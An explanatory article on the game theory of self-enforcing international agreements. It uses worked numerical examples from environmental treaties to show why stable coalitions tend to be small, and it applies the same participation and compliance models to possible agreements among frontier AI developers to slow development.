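# Coalition size and participation thresholds in self-enforcing agreements, from environmental treaties to AI restraint

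## What makes an agreement self-enforcing?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every member prefers to join and keep, even though no outside authority can compel them to. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the early 1990s, economists have applied it to treaties on pollution, fisheries and climate. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took the lack of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of such treaties and asked what they could still achieve. Researchers now also ask whether the states and companies that build the most capable AI systems could agree to slow down, and whether the agreement would hold.

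Companies that sign a contract can usually rely on a court to make a defaulter pay, but states that sign a treaty cannot. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state takes on treaty obligations only by consenting to them, for instance through signature or ratification. A treaty is void if one state extracts it from another by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative; the states involved must first accept its jurisdiction. Its judgments then bind them, but as the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out in a chapter on environmental agreements, nobody can force a losing state to bear the penalty.

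Leaving a treaty is harder in law than refusing to join one. A member may withdraw if the text allows it or all the parties agree. Without an exit clause or unanimous agreement, withdrawal is lawful only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Even so, Canada pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). The latest American exit from Paris took effect on January 27, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

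### Free riding

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple game to examine what a government would choose if the law leaves membership up to it. Five identical countries each decide whether to restrain their pollution. Restraint lowers a country's own payoff by 4 and adds 3 to the payoff of every country in the group, itself included. A country that restrains itself therefore ends up 1 worse off, while the other four gain 12 between them. If all five restrain their pollution, each receives 11 (five times 3, less 4), compared with 0 if none does. A country that stops while the other four continue receives 12.

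So whatever the others do, a country gets 1 more by stopping than by continuing. If all five countries follow this reasoning, each gets zero instead of 11. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A country that gets 12 by stopping while the others continue is free riding, which means it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself. It may have nothing against the goal and want the others to continue.

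The trap would disappear if restraint cost 2 instead of 4, because each country would then restrain itself without a treaty. Barrett argues that the ozone layer was close to this case, since the benefit of banning ozone-depleting chemicals was so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country imposed one. Diplomats still had to win over poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

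One remedy is for every country to restrain itself as long as the others do, with a single defection ending the arrangement for good. In theory, this threat works for any number of patient players who interact indefinitely. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate after a defection. If one of the five countries drops out, the remaining four still receive 8 each by continuing and nothing by giving up, so they would rather continue, and the country considering dropping out knows this. Barrett therefore requires that each country be acting in its own interest and that the members never reach a point where they would all prefer to replace the plan with a better one. The second condition rules out most of the severe threats.

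### The participation game

Economists build both demands into a two-stage model called the participation game. In the first stage, each of n parties decides whether to sign, leaving k signatories and n − k outsiders. In the second stage, the signatories act as a single player and maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. (Barrett has signatories move before outsiders in the second stage, but the order does not matter to outsiders in his game because they never restrain themselves.) Each party can work out beforehand what would follow from each value of k, and uses this to decide whether to sign.

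Write S(k) for the payoff of each signatory when there are k signatories, and O(k) for the payoff of each outsider. In the five-country example they are:

| Signatories, k | Signatory's payoff, S(k) | Outsider's payoff, O(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

A lone signatory has nobody to act jointly with, so it does not restrain itself and everyone gets nothing. With two or more signatories, restraint benefits the group, both columns rise with k, and the outsider does better than the signatory in every row.

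That last fact might suggest that no agreement can survive. It is the wrong comparison, though, because a party that leaves changes k. The right one has two parts:

- An agreement with k signatories is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving: S(k) ≥ O(k − 1).
- It is *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining: O(k) ≥ S(k + 1).

A group of signatories that passes both tests is a stable coalition. When all n parties have signed, the external test holds automatically because nobody is left to join. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues devised the two tests in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983) to determine when a price cartel would hold together, and environmental economists later borrowed them. In both tests, one party changes its membership while everyone else's stays fixed, though the others may change their behaviour in response.

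In the table, the stable coalition has two members. An agreement among all five countries is not internally stable, because each receives 11 and a country that left would receive O(4), which is 12. Smaller agreements also fail this test with four members, who each receive 8 but would get 9 by leaving, and with three, who each receive 5 but would get 6. An agreement of two is internally stable because each signatory receives 2, and if one left, the other would be the only signatory and would stop restraining itself, so the leaver would get nothing. It is also externally stable, because a third country would receive 5 by joining and 6 by staying out.

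The two signatories stay in the treaty because if either left, the other would stop restraining itself too. The three outsiders are better off, so any country would rather be one of them. Barrett notes that the treaty has turned a prisoners' dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each player hopes the others will give way. Because the countries are identical, the model does not determine which two will sign. If they announce their decisions one after another, the first three refuse and the last two join, because they can see that no one else is left to do so.

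Countries in this example face an all-or-nothing choice. In other versions they choose how much to do, and the pressure against leaving is a matter of degree. The FAO chapter works through a case with ten identical countries, taken from Barrett's earlier work. An outsider always cuts its pollution by 40 units. Each of two signatories cuts by 80, and each of three by 120, because a larger group counts the benefit to more members when it decides how much to cut. A country that leaves a group of three saves the cost of cutting 80 units, but the two remaining members also reduce their cuts from 120 to 80. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, since a signatory's payoff in a group of three, S(3), and an outsider's payoff when two countries sign, O(2), are both 4,600. By convention an indifferent country signs, so the group of three is stable. A fourth country would stay out, because joining would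 lower its payoff from 6,200 to 5,600.

When a member leaves, the remaining members do less because that now suits them. The punishment is therefore believable, and nobody has to vote for sanctions. But it is also limited, because the members cut back only as far as suits them. Models of this kind typically end with only a few signatories when full cooperation would bring large gains. In *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer trace this pattern to Barrett's 1994 paper.

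### Joining and complying

Parties can free ride on an agreement by staying out or by signing and then breaking its terms. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, separates the two and adds a prior condition, that each member must do better under the agreement than with no agreement at all. Economists have found it too difficult to put everything into one model, so they use participation models to study who joins, assuming that members then keep their promises, and compliance models to study whether a given set of members will keep them. As Finus concedes, participation models understate the free-rider problem because they assume compliance.

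The climate treaties show a shortfall in participation. By the early 2000s the framework convention on climate change, a declaration of concern without specific targets, had 186 parties, but only 38 industrialised countries had originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol that followed it. The convention on trade in endangered species had a compliance problem instead. Finus cites counts of more than 300 infractions a year by its parties.

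International law also treats compliance and participation differently. A state must carry out in good faith the treaties it has joined, but no comparable rule obliges it to join. Barrett applied this distinction to a dispute among treaty scholars. Chayes and Chayes had argued that states generally keep their agreements because of a norm of compliance, with little need for sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid agreements that require much of them. Barrett accepted Chayes and Chayes's premise and solved the game assuming that every signatory complies fully. In the five-country example, which uses this assumption, free riding still defeats the full agreement.

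He went further and argued that participation is a harder problem than compliance. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as it would outside the treaty. So an agreement that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, and it needs no separate means of enforcing compliance.

This argument holds only if cheating is visible, and Barrett's game assumes that everyone can observe everyone's actions. In the five-country example, a member of the stable pair gets 2 if it complies and nothing if it leaves openly, because its partner then stops restraining itself too. But if it stays in the agreement and secretly stops restraining itself, it gets 3, because its partner doesn't notice and carries on. An agreement can therefore withstand open departures and still collapse under concealed violations, which matters a good deal for any activity that a party can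 carry out inside a building.

### Why apply the model to AI?

The case for applying the model to AI assumes that slower development lowers a danger shared by everyone, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI at or near the highest current level of capability. If it slows down, it alone bears the resulting loss of revenue or position, while everyone gets the added safety. Each developer may therefore prefer that the others slow down, just as each of the five countries preferred that the others cut their pollution.

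*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a danger shared by all competitors. The leader and the followers receive different shares of the prize, but each one's payoff includes the same damage D, weighted by the probability that safety research has fallen short. That probability declines the longer the research continues before deployment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a common objection to AI agreements, that a participating state would be too strongly tempted to defect and gain an advantage in the race.

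Compliance is as much a concern here as participation. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from the expectation that every party will want assurance that the others are not running secret projects. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country, treating voluntary entry and costly monitoring separately. In that model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

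The comparison is uncertain in several ways, starting with the payoffs. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty saves money and harms the members only through its pollution. A developer that stays out of an AI agreement might overtake the members, who could then be worse off than if they had never slowed down. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If a developer's own share of the danger outweighed what it would give up by stopping, it would have reason to stop regardless of what the others did, and its position would be closer to that of the industrial countries facing ozone loss.

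It is also unclear who counts as a party. The work on hardware-enabled guarantees treats the race as one between two major states or blocs. In Barrett's game two parties always reach full cooperation, but five or ten developers may not. Some of the parties are also companies, and Barrett warned against applying his theory to them without care. Where the law lets firms cooperate, they can write a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing, but where the law forbids it, they may be unable to negotiate openly. Two laboratories under one government are also in a different position from two under rival governments, even if the technical danger is the same.

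## How many parties join, and why fewer when the gains are large?

The five-country game in the previous section ended with two signatories, but with other costs and benefits the number can be anywhere from two to all of the parties. In the simplest model, it depends only on the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit that restraint brings to a single party. When that ratio is low, few parties sign, even though a full agreement would be worth a great deal compared with its cost.

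### The linear model

Suppose there are n identical parties. A party that restrains itself bears a cost c and gives every party, itself included, a benefit b. The cost is larger than b, so no party acts alone, but smaller than nb, the benefit to the whole group, so all would be better off if all acted. The model is linear because each further act of restraint adds the same b. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, start from this game as presumably the simplest one available.

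A coalition of k members can do nothing, which gives each member zero, or restrain itself, which gives each member kb − c. It therefore restrains itself only if k is at least c/b. The stable size, k*, is the smallest whole number that meets this condition. In the five-country game, c was 4 and b was 3, so c/b was about 1.33 and k* was 2.

A coalition of k* members passes both stability tests. If a member leaves, the k* − 1 who remain are too few to benefit from restraint, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. By staying, it gets k*b − c, which is zero or more. An outsider already gets k*b. If it joined, it would gain another b but lose c, which is larger. A coalition bigger than k* fails the internal test because the remaining members carry on after one departure, so the leaver saves c and gives up only b.

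Kováč and Schmidt note that the game also has trivial equilibria, in which so few parties sign that none restrains itself and one more signature would change nothing. If restraint is worthwhile only with at least seven members, a group of three is such an equilibrium. Most authors assume that the parties will form the active coalition instead.

With ten parties, a cost of 1 and b = 0.15, c/b is 6.67 and seven parties join. Each signatory gets 7 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.05, and each outsider gets 1.05. If one of the seven left, the other six would each receive only 0.90 for a cost of 1, so they would stop contributing, and the party that left would get zero instead of 0.05. An outsider that joined as the eighth member would get 0.20 instead of 1.05. Together the ten parties gain 3.5, compared with 5 if all of them joined.

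With b = 0.4, c/b is 2.5 and only three join. Each signatory gets 0.2 and each outsider 1.2. If one signatory left, the other two would receive 0.8 each for a cost of 1 and would stop. A fourth party would get 0.6 by joining, half of what it has outside. The total gain is 9, out of a possible 30. Other values of b fill in the pattern:

| Benefit, b | Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain | Possible gain | Share |
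|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 0.10 | – | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.22 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 16 | 80 | 20% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, treaties achieve a smaller share of the possible gain but a larger total gain. A world with b = 0.4 is better off under its three-party treaty than a world with b = 0.15 under its seven-party treaty, but it also leaves a much larger gain unrealized, 21 instead of 1.5. The total gain does not rise steadily with b. At b = 0.49, three parties join and the total is 11.7. At b = 0.51, two parties are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the third drops out and the total falls to 8.2.

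Larger benefits make free riding less attractive in this model. A party that leaves a full agreement while the others carry on gains c − b, which is 0.85 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Fewer parties join when b is large because the others respond differently to a departure. When b is small, restraint is barely worthwhile even for a large group, so a single departure is enough to end it. Each of the seven signatories is therefore pivotal, meaning that the agreement would not take effect without it. When b is large, the remaining parties still find restraint worthwhile after one leaves, and a party that knows this has no reason to stay.

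The total gain is k(nb − c) if k parties restrain themselves and n(nb − c) if all do, so a treaty with k* members achieves k*/n of the possible gain. Since k* is c/b rounded up, this share is roughly c/(nb), the cost of one party's restraint divided by its benefit to the whole group. If that benefit is four times the cost, the treaty achieves about a quarter of the possible gain, or a little more because of rounding.

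"Large gains" here must mean large relative to the cost. Multiplying both b and c by a hundred makes every gain a hundred times larger, but the same number of parties join. The total number of parties does not affect k* either. With b = 0.4, three parties sign whether there are ten in total or a hundred, and when there are a hundred, the agreement secures 3% of the possible gain.

Barrett applied a slightly more general version of this game to worldwide treaties in 1998. Full cooperation is stable only if the loss of one member would make all the others stop. With 200 countries, restraint must be worth its cost when all 200 take part but not when only 199 do. Each country then gets back at most about $1.005 for every $1 it spends. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can hold all the world's countries to full cooperation only when a global agreement isn't really needed.

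### Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco

The early papers used different models and found small coalitions. Hoel (1992), in *International Environment Conventions*, took the two-stage game from an unpublished 1989 paper by Barrett and let the countries differ. His 100 countries earned the same revenue from emitting, but some cared a great deal about the damage and one did not care at all. Members of the agreement all cut emissions by the same percentage, which the median member chose.

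Hoel first let a country join whenever it would be better off than with no agreement. Under that test, 67 countries joined and cut their emissions by 45%, and the world gained 8.28 out of a possible 12.5. He then applied the stricter test of the participation game, in which a country compares joining with staying out while the others cooperate. Two countries joined, and they cut their emissions from 0.99 to 0.98. Hoel concluded that this was practically the same as no agreement. The total number of countries hardly affected the result. Two would sign out of ten million, and three out of a hundred million.

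The gap between 67 signatories and two comes entirely from the choice of test. Most countries in Hoel's example prefer the treaty to no treaty, so a negotiator could truthfully report wide support, but that preference is not enough to make them sign.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, called the two tests profitability and stability. Coalitions that passed both existed but included only a few countries. Larger ones were stable where countries' environments depended little on one another, or where the harm from a country's own emissions was nearly independent of how much pollution arrived from abroad. In the second case, outsiders have little reason to pollute more when members pollute less.

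Carraro and Siniscalco's published version (1993) added that members could enlarge the coalition by paying others to join out of their own gains, but only with some form of commitment. The ten-party example with b = 0.4 shows why. If a fourth party joined, each signatory's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The first three could pay the newcomer 0.2 each, which would bring it up to the 1.2 it had outside, and still keep 0.4 each. But any one of the three could then get 1.2 instead of 0.4 by leaving, because the other three members would carry on. Carraro and Siniscalco found that, with enough commitment, such schemes could extend cooperation to every country.

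### Two, three or four signatories

Three countries sign in the FAO chapter's ten-country example, where each further unit of pollution costs more to cut than the last. Economists use costs of this kind more often than the linear model's all-or-nothing choice. Suppose that each unit of pollution cut is worth w to every country, and that a country which cuts q units pays hq²/2. An outsider then cuts w/h, and each member of a coalition of k cuts k times as much. From the chapter's formulas, the difference between what a member gets by staying and what it would get by leaving is

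S(k) − O(k − 1) = (w²/2h)(k − 1)(3 − k).

This is zero when k is 3 and negative when k is larger. Its sign doesn't depend on w, h or the number of countries, so three countries sign however harmful the pollution is.

So in this version the coalition stays the same size as the gains grow. The ten countries together obtain 38,000 with no agreement, 57,200 with three signatories and 200,000 with full cooperation, so the treaty secures 12% of the possible gain. With 100 countries it would secure about 0.1%.

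The inverse relation returns when the benefit of further cuts also falls as total cuts rise, as in the main version of the model in Barrett's 1994 paper. In that version, signatories choose their cuts first and outsiders respond. Under these assumptions, a stable coalition can include anywhere from two countries to all of them, but it is large only when cooperation adds little.

Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, worked through an example with ten countries. Five sign, but the treaty raises the ten countries' combined payoff only from 7,255.1 to 7,279.1, about a fifth of the gain from full cooperation. Even full cooperation would raise the payoff only to 7,377.0, 1.7% above its level without a treaty, because countries acting alone already make 87% of the cuts that full cooperation requires.

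Moving first matters because outsiders respond to what the members do. If the members cut a lot, further cuts bring less benefit, so the outsiders cut less. Members who choose first can allow for this, and a small coalition will exploit it by cutting less itself and leaving more to the outsiders. In Osmani and Tol's example, three members cut 5.5 units each and the outsiders cut 9.6 each. Total cuts come to 84.0, below the 85.7 that the countries would make with no treaty.

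A larger coalition cuts more than the outsiders do. But a member that leaves the group of five reduces its own cut only from 9.7 to 9.0 units, because the remaining four cut less and shift work onto the outsiders, which now include the former member. Leaving would lower total cuts from 87.1 to 85.0 and the member's payoff from 725.8 to 723.2, so it stays. If everyone chose at the same time, members could not shift work onto outsiders in this way, and the stable coalition would be smaller.

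Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the leadership model algebraically, whereas Barrett had used numerical simulation. They found that with quadratic benefits and costs and more than four countries, exactly one agreement is stable. It has two, three or four signatories, and their welfare is close to its lowest at that size. Similarly, in Osmani and Tol's figures, a signatory gets 725.8 in the stable group of five, while the lowest payoff for any coalition size is 725.6.

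A limit of four is hard to reconcile with Barrett's coalitions of any size, or with Osmani and Tol's five. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, traced the difficulty to Barrett not requiring emissions to be zero or more, so a country in his simulations could cut more pollution than it produced. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis avoided this by keeping to cases in which every country's best choice leaves it with some emissions, which economists call an interior solution. In a corner solution, the best choice is at a limit, here zero emissions. Rubio and Ulph showed that larger coalitions can be stable at the corner, because members that have already reached zero cannot be required to cut more as the coalition grows.

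In the linear model, every solution is a corner: each party restrains itself fully or not at all. Seven parties out of ten can hold together because one departure would take the coalition from full restraint to none, whereas in the FAO example the remaining members would only cut less. The limit of four therefore applies to quadratic models with interior solutions, not to treaties in general.

Larger coalitions don't help much either. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, separated a country's choice of how much to emit from its choice of how much to spend on cleanup. When cleanup is cheap, outsiders respond strongly to what members do, so the advantage of moving first is large and so is the coalition. But countries would do cheap cleanup on their own, so the treaty adds little. When cleanup is expensive, a large coalition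 forms only if damage is high relative to the benefits of production, and the solution then requires negative net emissions, which the paper treats as impossible. If emissions can't go below zero, the stable coalition is only slightly larger than usual. The paper describes the present climate as a case of high damage and high cleanup costs.

### Punishments that survive renegotiation

All these models let the members respond to a departure only once. Barrett's second model of 1994 was a repeated game, so members can again threaten to end cooperation for good after one defection. In the FAO's ten-country example, full cooperation gives each country 20,000 per period. A country that cheats while the other nine cooperate gets 36,200 once and, if they carry out the threat, 3,800 in every later period. By the FAO chapter's calculation, a country gains nothing by cheating if it values the next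 period's payoff at least half as much as the present one.

But this threat would not survive renegotiation, because nine countries would each have to accept 3,800 instead of 20,000 to punish the tenth. A punishment survives renegotiation only if the cheater does not gain from cheating, even when it responds to the punishment as well as it can, and the others do at least as well while punishing as they would by going back to cooperation.

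In the linear model, a cheater makes amends by restraining itself for a time while the others do not, so each of the others receives b. If they forgave the cheater and all n countries restrained themselves, each would receive nb − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least nb − c, which means that (n − 1)b must be no more than c. With c = 1 and b = 0.15, this holds for up to seven countries. If all seven cooperated, each would receive 0.05, so the six punishers prefer the 0.15 they get from punishing. With eight countries, each would receive 0.20 by forgiving the cheater, so the others would not carry out the punishment. If b rises to 0.4, the limit falls to three countries.

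These are the same numbers as the participation game produced. Barrett proved in 1998 that the two conditions coincide whenever what a party gives up by taking part does not depend on how many others take part. In both models, the remaining members must prefer to stop, whether because restraint no longer benefits them or to punish. The larger the group, the more its members lose by punishing, and above a certain size they will not do it.

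With other payoffs, repetition can greatly increase cooperation. The FAO chapter considers a case where every unit of pollution costs the same to cut and each further cut is worth less. The participation game supports no coalition in this case, but the repeated game supports full cooperation among up to 102 countries when a unit costs 0.65 to cut, and up to 67 when it costs 0.99. For a group of a given size, the gains from cooperation are more than twice as large at the higher cost, so larger gains again go with fewer countries, though the numbers of countries are much higher.

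In another of the chapter's examples, 20 rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve biological diversity. If conservation is very cheap, as many as 23 donors could sustain full cooperation, so all 20 can, but their combined gain is 0.2. If it costs a hundred times as much, the possible gain is 182.3, but no more than three donors could sustain full cooperation.

These figures are upper bounds. They give the size of the largest group that could sustain full cooperation if countries cared almost as much about the future as about the present. They don't show whether a larger group would cooperate partially or not at all. Barrett's two models differ considerably on how many countries can cooperate, but both imply that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

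### The paradox of international agreements

Kolstad and Toman named this pattern the "paradox of international agreements" in a survey of the economics of climate policy. They argued that a self-enforcing agreement is easiest to reach when the stakes are small or when no other option exists. Problems like climate change fall between these extremes, because the total risk may be large but most of each country's benefit comes from what others do. They concluded from Barrett's 1994 results that a treaty works only if the gains are modest or the participants very few, and that neither condition suits an agreement among most of the world's countries.

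They explained the paradox by the incentive to free ride, which they said grows with the gains from cooperation. This fits the FAO's example, where a country that left a full agreement of ten would gain 12,600, an amount that rises with the value of cutting pollution. But it doesn't fit the linear model, where the coalition shrinks as the benefit rises even though the reward for leaving falls. The more general explanation is that the more cooperation is worth to the remaining members, the less credibly they can threaten to stop cooperating if a country leaves.

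Kolstad and Toman added a practical reason to expect little from a treaty among a few large emitters. Restrictions in some countries can push polluting activity into others, and estimates of this leakage ranged from a few per cent to more than a third of the reductions that industrialised countries would make. The linear model leaves leakage out because countries outside the treaty never restrain their emissions, so they have no restraint to relax. Its shares of 70% and 30% therefore overstate what a partial treaty would achieve, to the extent that leakage occurs.

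In the linear model, the other extreme in their account, where acting is the only option left, begins when b exceeds c. With ten parties and a cost c of 1, a benefit b of 0.99 produces a treaty of two parties and a total gain of 17.8 out of a possible 89. If b rises to 1.01, each party gains from its own restraint even if no one else acts, so all ten act without a treaty and the total gain is 91.

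## Which assumptions does the small-coalition result depend on?

Most models that predict small coalitions assume that each further cut costs more than the last, that the parties are identical, that signatories do everything that serves their joint interest, that a party that leaves expects the others to stay, and that the parties negotiate only once. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and a suitable change can produce a coalition of any size. But a larger coalition helps only if its members also do more, and often they do not.

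The FAO chapter's ten-country example provides a benchmark. One unit of pollution is the amount a country cuts when it acts alone, and one unit of payoff is what that cut is worth to one country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2. An outsider cuts one unit, and each of k signatories cuts k units. Each country gets 9.5 without an agreement and 50 if all ten sign. The stable coalition of three achieves 12% of the gain that full participation would bring.

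### Costs that flatten out

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, split the decision to join into two steps. In the first, the newcomer raises its cut from one unit to the level of the existing members. This leaves it worse off, because one unit was already its best choice. In the second, all members, including the newcomer, cut more because each cut now benefits one more member. The newcomer gains from this joint increase, and it signs if that gain is at least as large as its loss from the first step.

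In the ten-country example, the third country to join loses 0.5 by matching the other two and gains 0.5 from the joint increase, so it is indifferent and signs. The tenth would lose 32 by matching the other nine and still gain only 0.5 from the joint increase.

These figures assume that the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of cuts, rises in a straight line. Karp and Simon proved that at most three countries sign if it rises in a straight line or ever more steeply, as long as each unit of cuts brings the same benefit. If the marginal cost flattens out, any number can sign. Suppose that above nine units it rises only 1/64 as fast. Nine signatories would still cut nine units each, but ten would cut 73 each. The joint increase from nine to 73 is worth 32 to the tenth country, exactly what it loses by matching the others' nine units, so a coalition of all ten is stable, as is a coalition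 of three.

Karp and Simon argued that marginal costs can easily flatten when a country has several technologies to choose from. In one of their examples, a country can generate electricity from coal, gas or solar power. Suppose coal causes one unit of pollution, gas removes half of it at a cost of 0.6, and solar removes all of it at a cost of 2.8. Without gas, three countries out of ten would sign and switch to solar, for a total gain of 21.6. With gas available, a coalition of five is stable. If one member left, the other four would use gas instead of solar, so a member gets 2.2 by staying and 2.0 by leaving. The total gain rises to 36, half the maximum possible.

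The coalition of five is fragile. Two countries that switch to gas also form a stable coalition, but their treaty gains only 8.8. If solar costs 3.05 instead of 2.8, a member of the larger group gets 1.95 by staying, so the group breaks up. The pair is then the only stable coalition that restrains anyone. Karp and Simon stressed that the stability of a large agreement may be sensitive to the exact numbers.

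A reply in the journal *Games*, *Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* (2019), confirmed that flattening costs can support large coalitions but found that such coalitions may do almost nothing. Countries have a reason to join an already large group only if their joining makes the other members cut several times as much. In an example with 100 countries, 23 sign, and each member's cut grows more than 100-fold when the last one joins. Every further entry would multiply the cuts again. Since no country can cut more than all its emissions, the cuts at 23 members must be tiny. Each member cuts about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of what it would in a full agreement.

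Karp and Simon's bent line is less extreme than the smooth curve in that example. If marginal cost rises 1/9 as fast after the first four units of cuts, five of the ten countries sign and cut 13 units each, compared with 58 each in a full agreement. The treaty achieves about a fifth of the possible gain. The solar coalition does better because its members stop cutting only when they have no pollution left, and at that point their marginal cost curve becomes vertical.

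*Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* argues that a large but partial coalition can achieve much only with this steepening, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless something in the technology caused it. The paper also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of the actual cost curve for greenhouse gases. Costs start below zero, rise almost in a straight line and then steepen. By Karp and Simon's theorem, a curve of that shape again produces a coalition of three or fewer.

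### Parties that differ

Hoel's 100 countries differed greatly in how much they cared about pollution, and only two signed. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) let countries differ both in what they gain by polluting and in what they suffer from it. As Grabisch and colleagues summarise the result, large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from emissions and suffer little damage. Such countries contribute little, so including them makes the agreement larger but hardly reduces emissions.

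An example by Grabisch and colleagues shows why a member that suffers little from pollution adds little to a coalition's emission cuts. Pollution harms three of their four countries and leaves the fourth untouched. Total emissions are 15.65 without an agreement and 14.40 in the stable outcome, where two of the harmed countries sign. Emissions would fall to 12.41 if the third harmed country joined them, but only to 13.33 if the unharmed country joined instead. A coalition sets its cuts according to the total harm to its members, and the unharmed country adds nothing to that total. It would cut as much as its two partners, but they would each cut slightly less than before, 1.33 instead of 1.44.

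The unharmed country has no reason to sign, since it gets 4.50 outside and 3.61 inside. But differences between countries allow a bargain that is unavailable to identical ones. By the paper's figures, the two harmed members would gain a total of 1.78 if the unharmed country signed. They could together pay it 0.89 to cover its loss, and none of the three would then gain by leaving. In the linear example with identical parties, however, members who paid a newcomer to join did better by leaving.

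Payments cannot keep all four countries in the agreement. The payoffs that each country would get by leaving while the other three stayed add up to 29.0, but the full agreement yields only 27.8 to distribute.

### Modest targets

The participation game assumes that signatories cut emissions by the amount that best serves their joint interest. Barrett (2002) and Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!* (2008), relax this assumption by letting signatories choose smaller cuts. Karp and Simon summarise the finding that coalitions with modest aims may succeed better than those that take full account of the damage to every member.

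The ten-country example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the treaty requires each of k signatories to cut only a fixed fraction of k units. The stability tests then give these results:

| Cut required of each signatory | Signatories | Units each one cuts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| 0.75k | 4 | 3 | 16% |
| 0.5k | 6 | 3 | 24% |
| 0.35k | 10 | 3.5 | 48% |
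| 0.2k | 10 | 2 | 21% |
| 0.1k | 10 | 1 | 0% |

Lowering the requirement from k to 0.35k raises participation enough to quadruple the gain. Below that level everyone has already signed, so weakening the treaty further only reduces restraint. At 0.1k, each of the ten signatories cuts only the one unit it would have cut without the treaty.

Lower targets attract members because the net cost of restraint falls faster than the loss from leaving. In a fully ambitious agreement of ten, cutting ten units instead of one leaves a member 40.5 worse off. If it left, the other nine would each cut one unit less, and it would lose only 9 as a result. With a target of 0.35k, or 3.5 units each, the net cost of restraint is 3.125 and the loss from leaving is 3.15, so the member is slightly better off staying.

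The treaty must still react to departures. If the other nine kept cutting 3.5 units after a member left, that member would save its 3.125 and lose nothing. A low target that stays fixed when members leave therefore does no better than a high one.

The modest treaty also depends on its members keeping it modest. Once all ten have signed, each gets about 29, but each would get 50 if they all moved to full ambition. If the parties expect that move, the modest treaty will attract no more signatories than an ambitious one. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) identifies the bargaining procedure as one influence on the result. It associates deep but narrow agreements with the top-down bargaining of the Kyoto Protocol, and broad but shallow ones with the Paris Agreement, where countries make their own pledges and then review them. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement.

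### What happens after an exit

A country that considers leaving a full agreement of ten must guess what the other nine will do. Its payoff is 50 if it stays. If it leaves and the other nine remain a coalition, as the usual stability test assumes, its payoff is 81.5. If the coalition dissolves and each country acts alone, its payoff is 9.5.

Chander and Tulkens built their theory in the 1990s on the second guess. They compared a full agreement with no agreement, and assumed that any departure would end the agreement entirely. If countries believe this, none wants to leave, and the world gets the entire possible gain. But Barrett's objection to permanent punishments applies here too. The nine remaining countries would each get 41.5 by continuing and 9.5 by giving up, so at least some of them would go on cooperating, as *Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* points out.

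The usual assumption is also hard to defend, because a coalition of nine is not stable. If one country can gain by leaving a group of ten, another can gain by leaving the remaining nine. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, as described by Grabisch and colleagues, proposed a position between the two assumptions. A farsighted country works out which further exits or entries its move would set off, and judges the move by the final outcome. A coalition is farsightedly stable if no country gains from a move once all of these later moves are counted.

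The chain of exits can be worked out from the bottom up for the ten countries, starting from the stable coalition of three:

| Members | Each member gets | If one leaves, exits stop at | The leaver ends up with | Does the coalition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
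| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |
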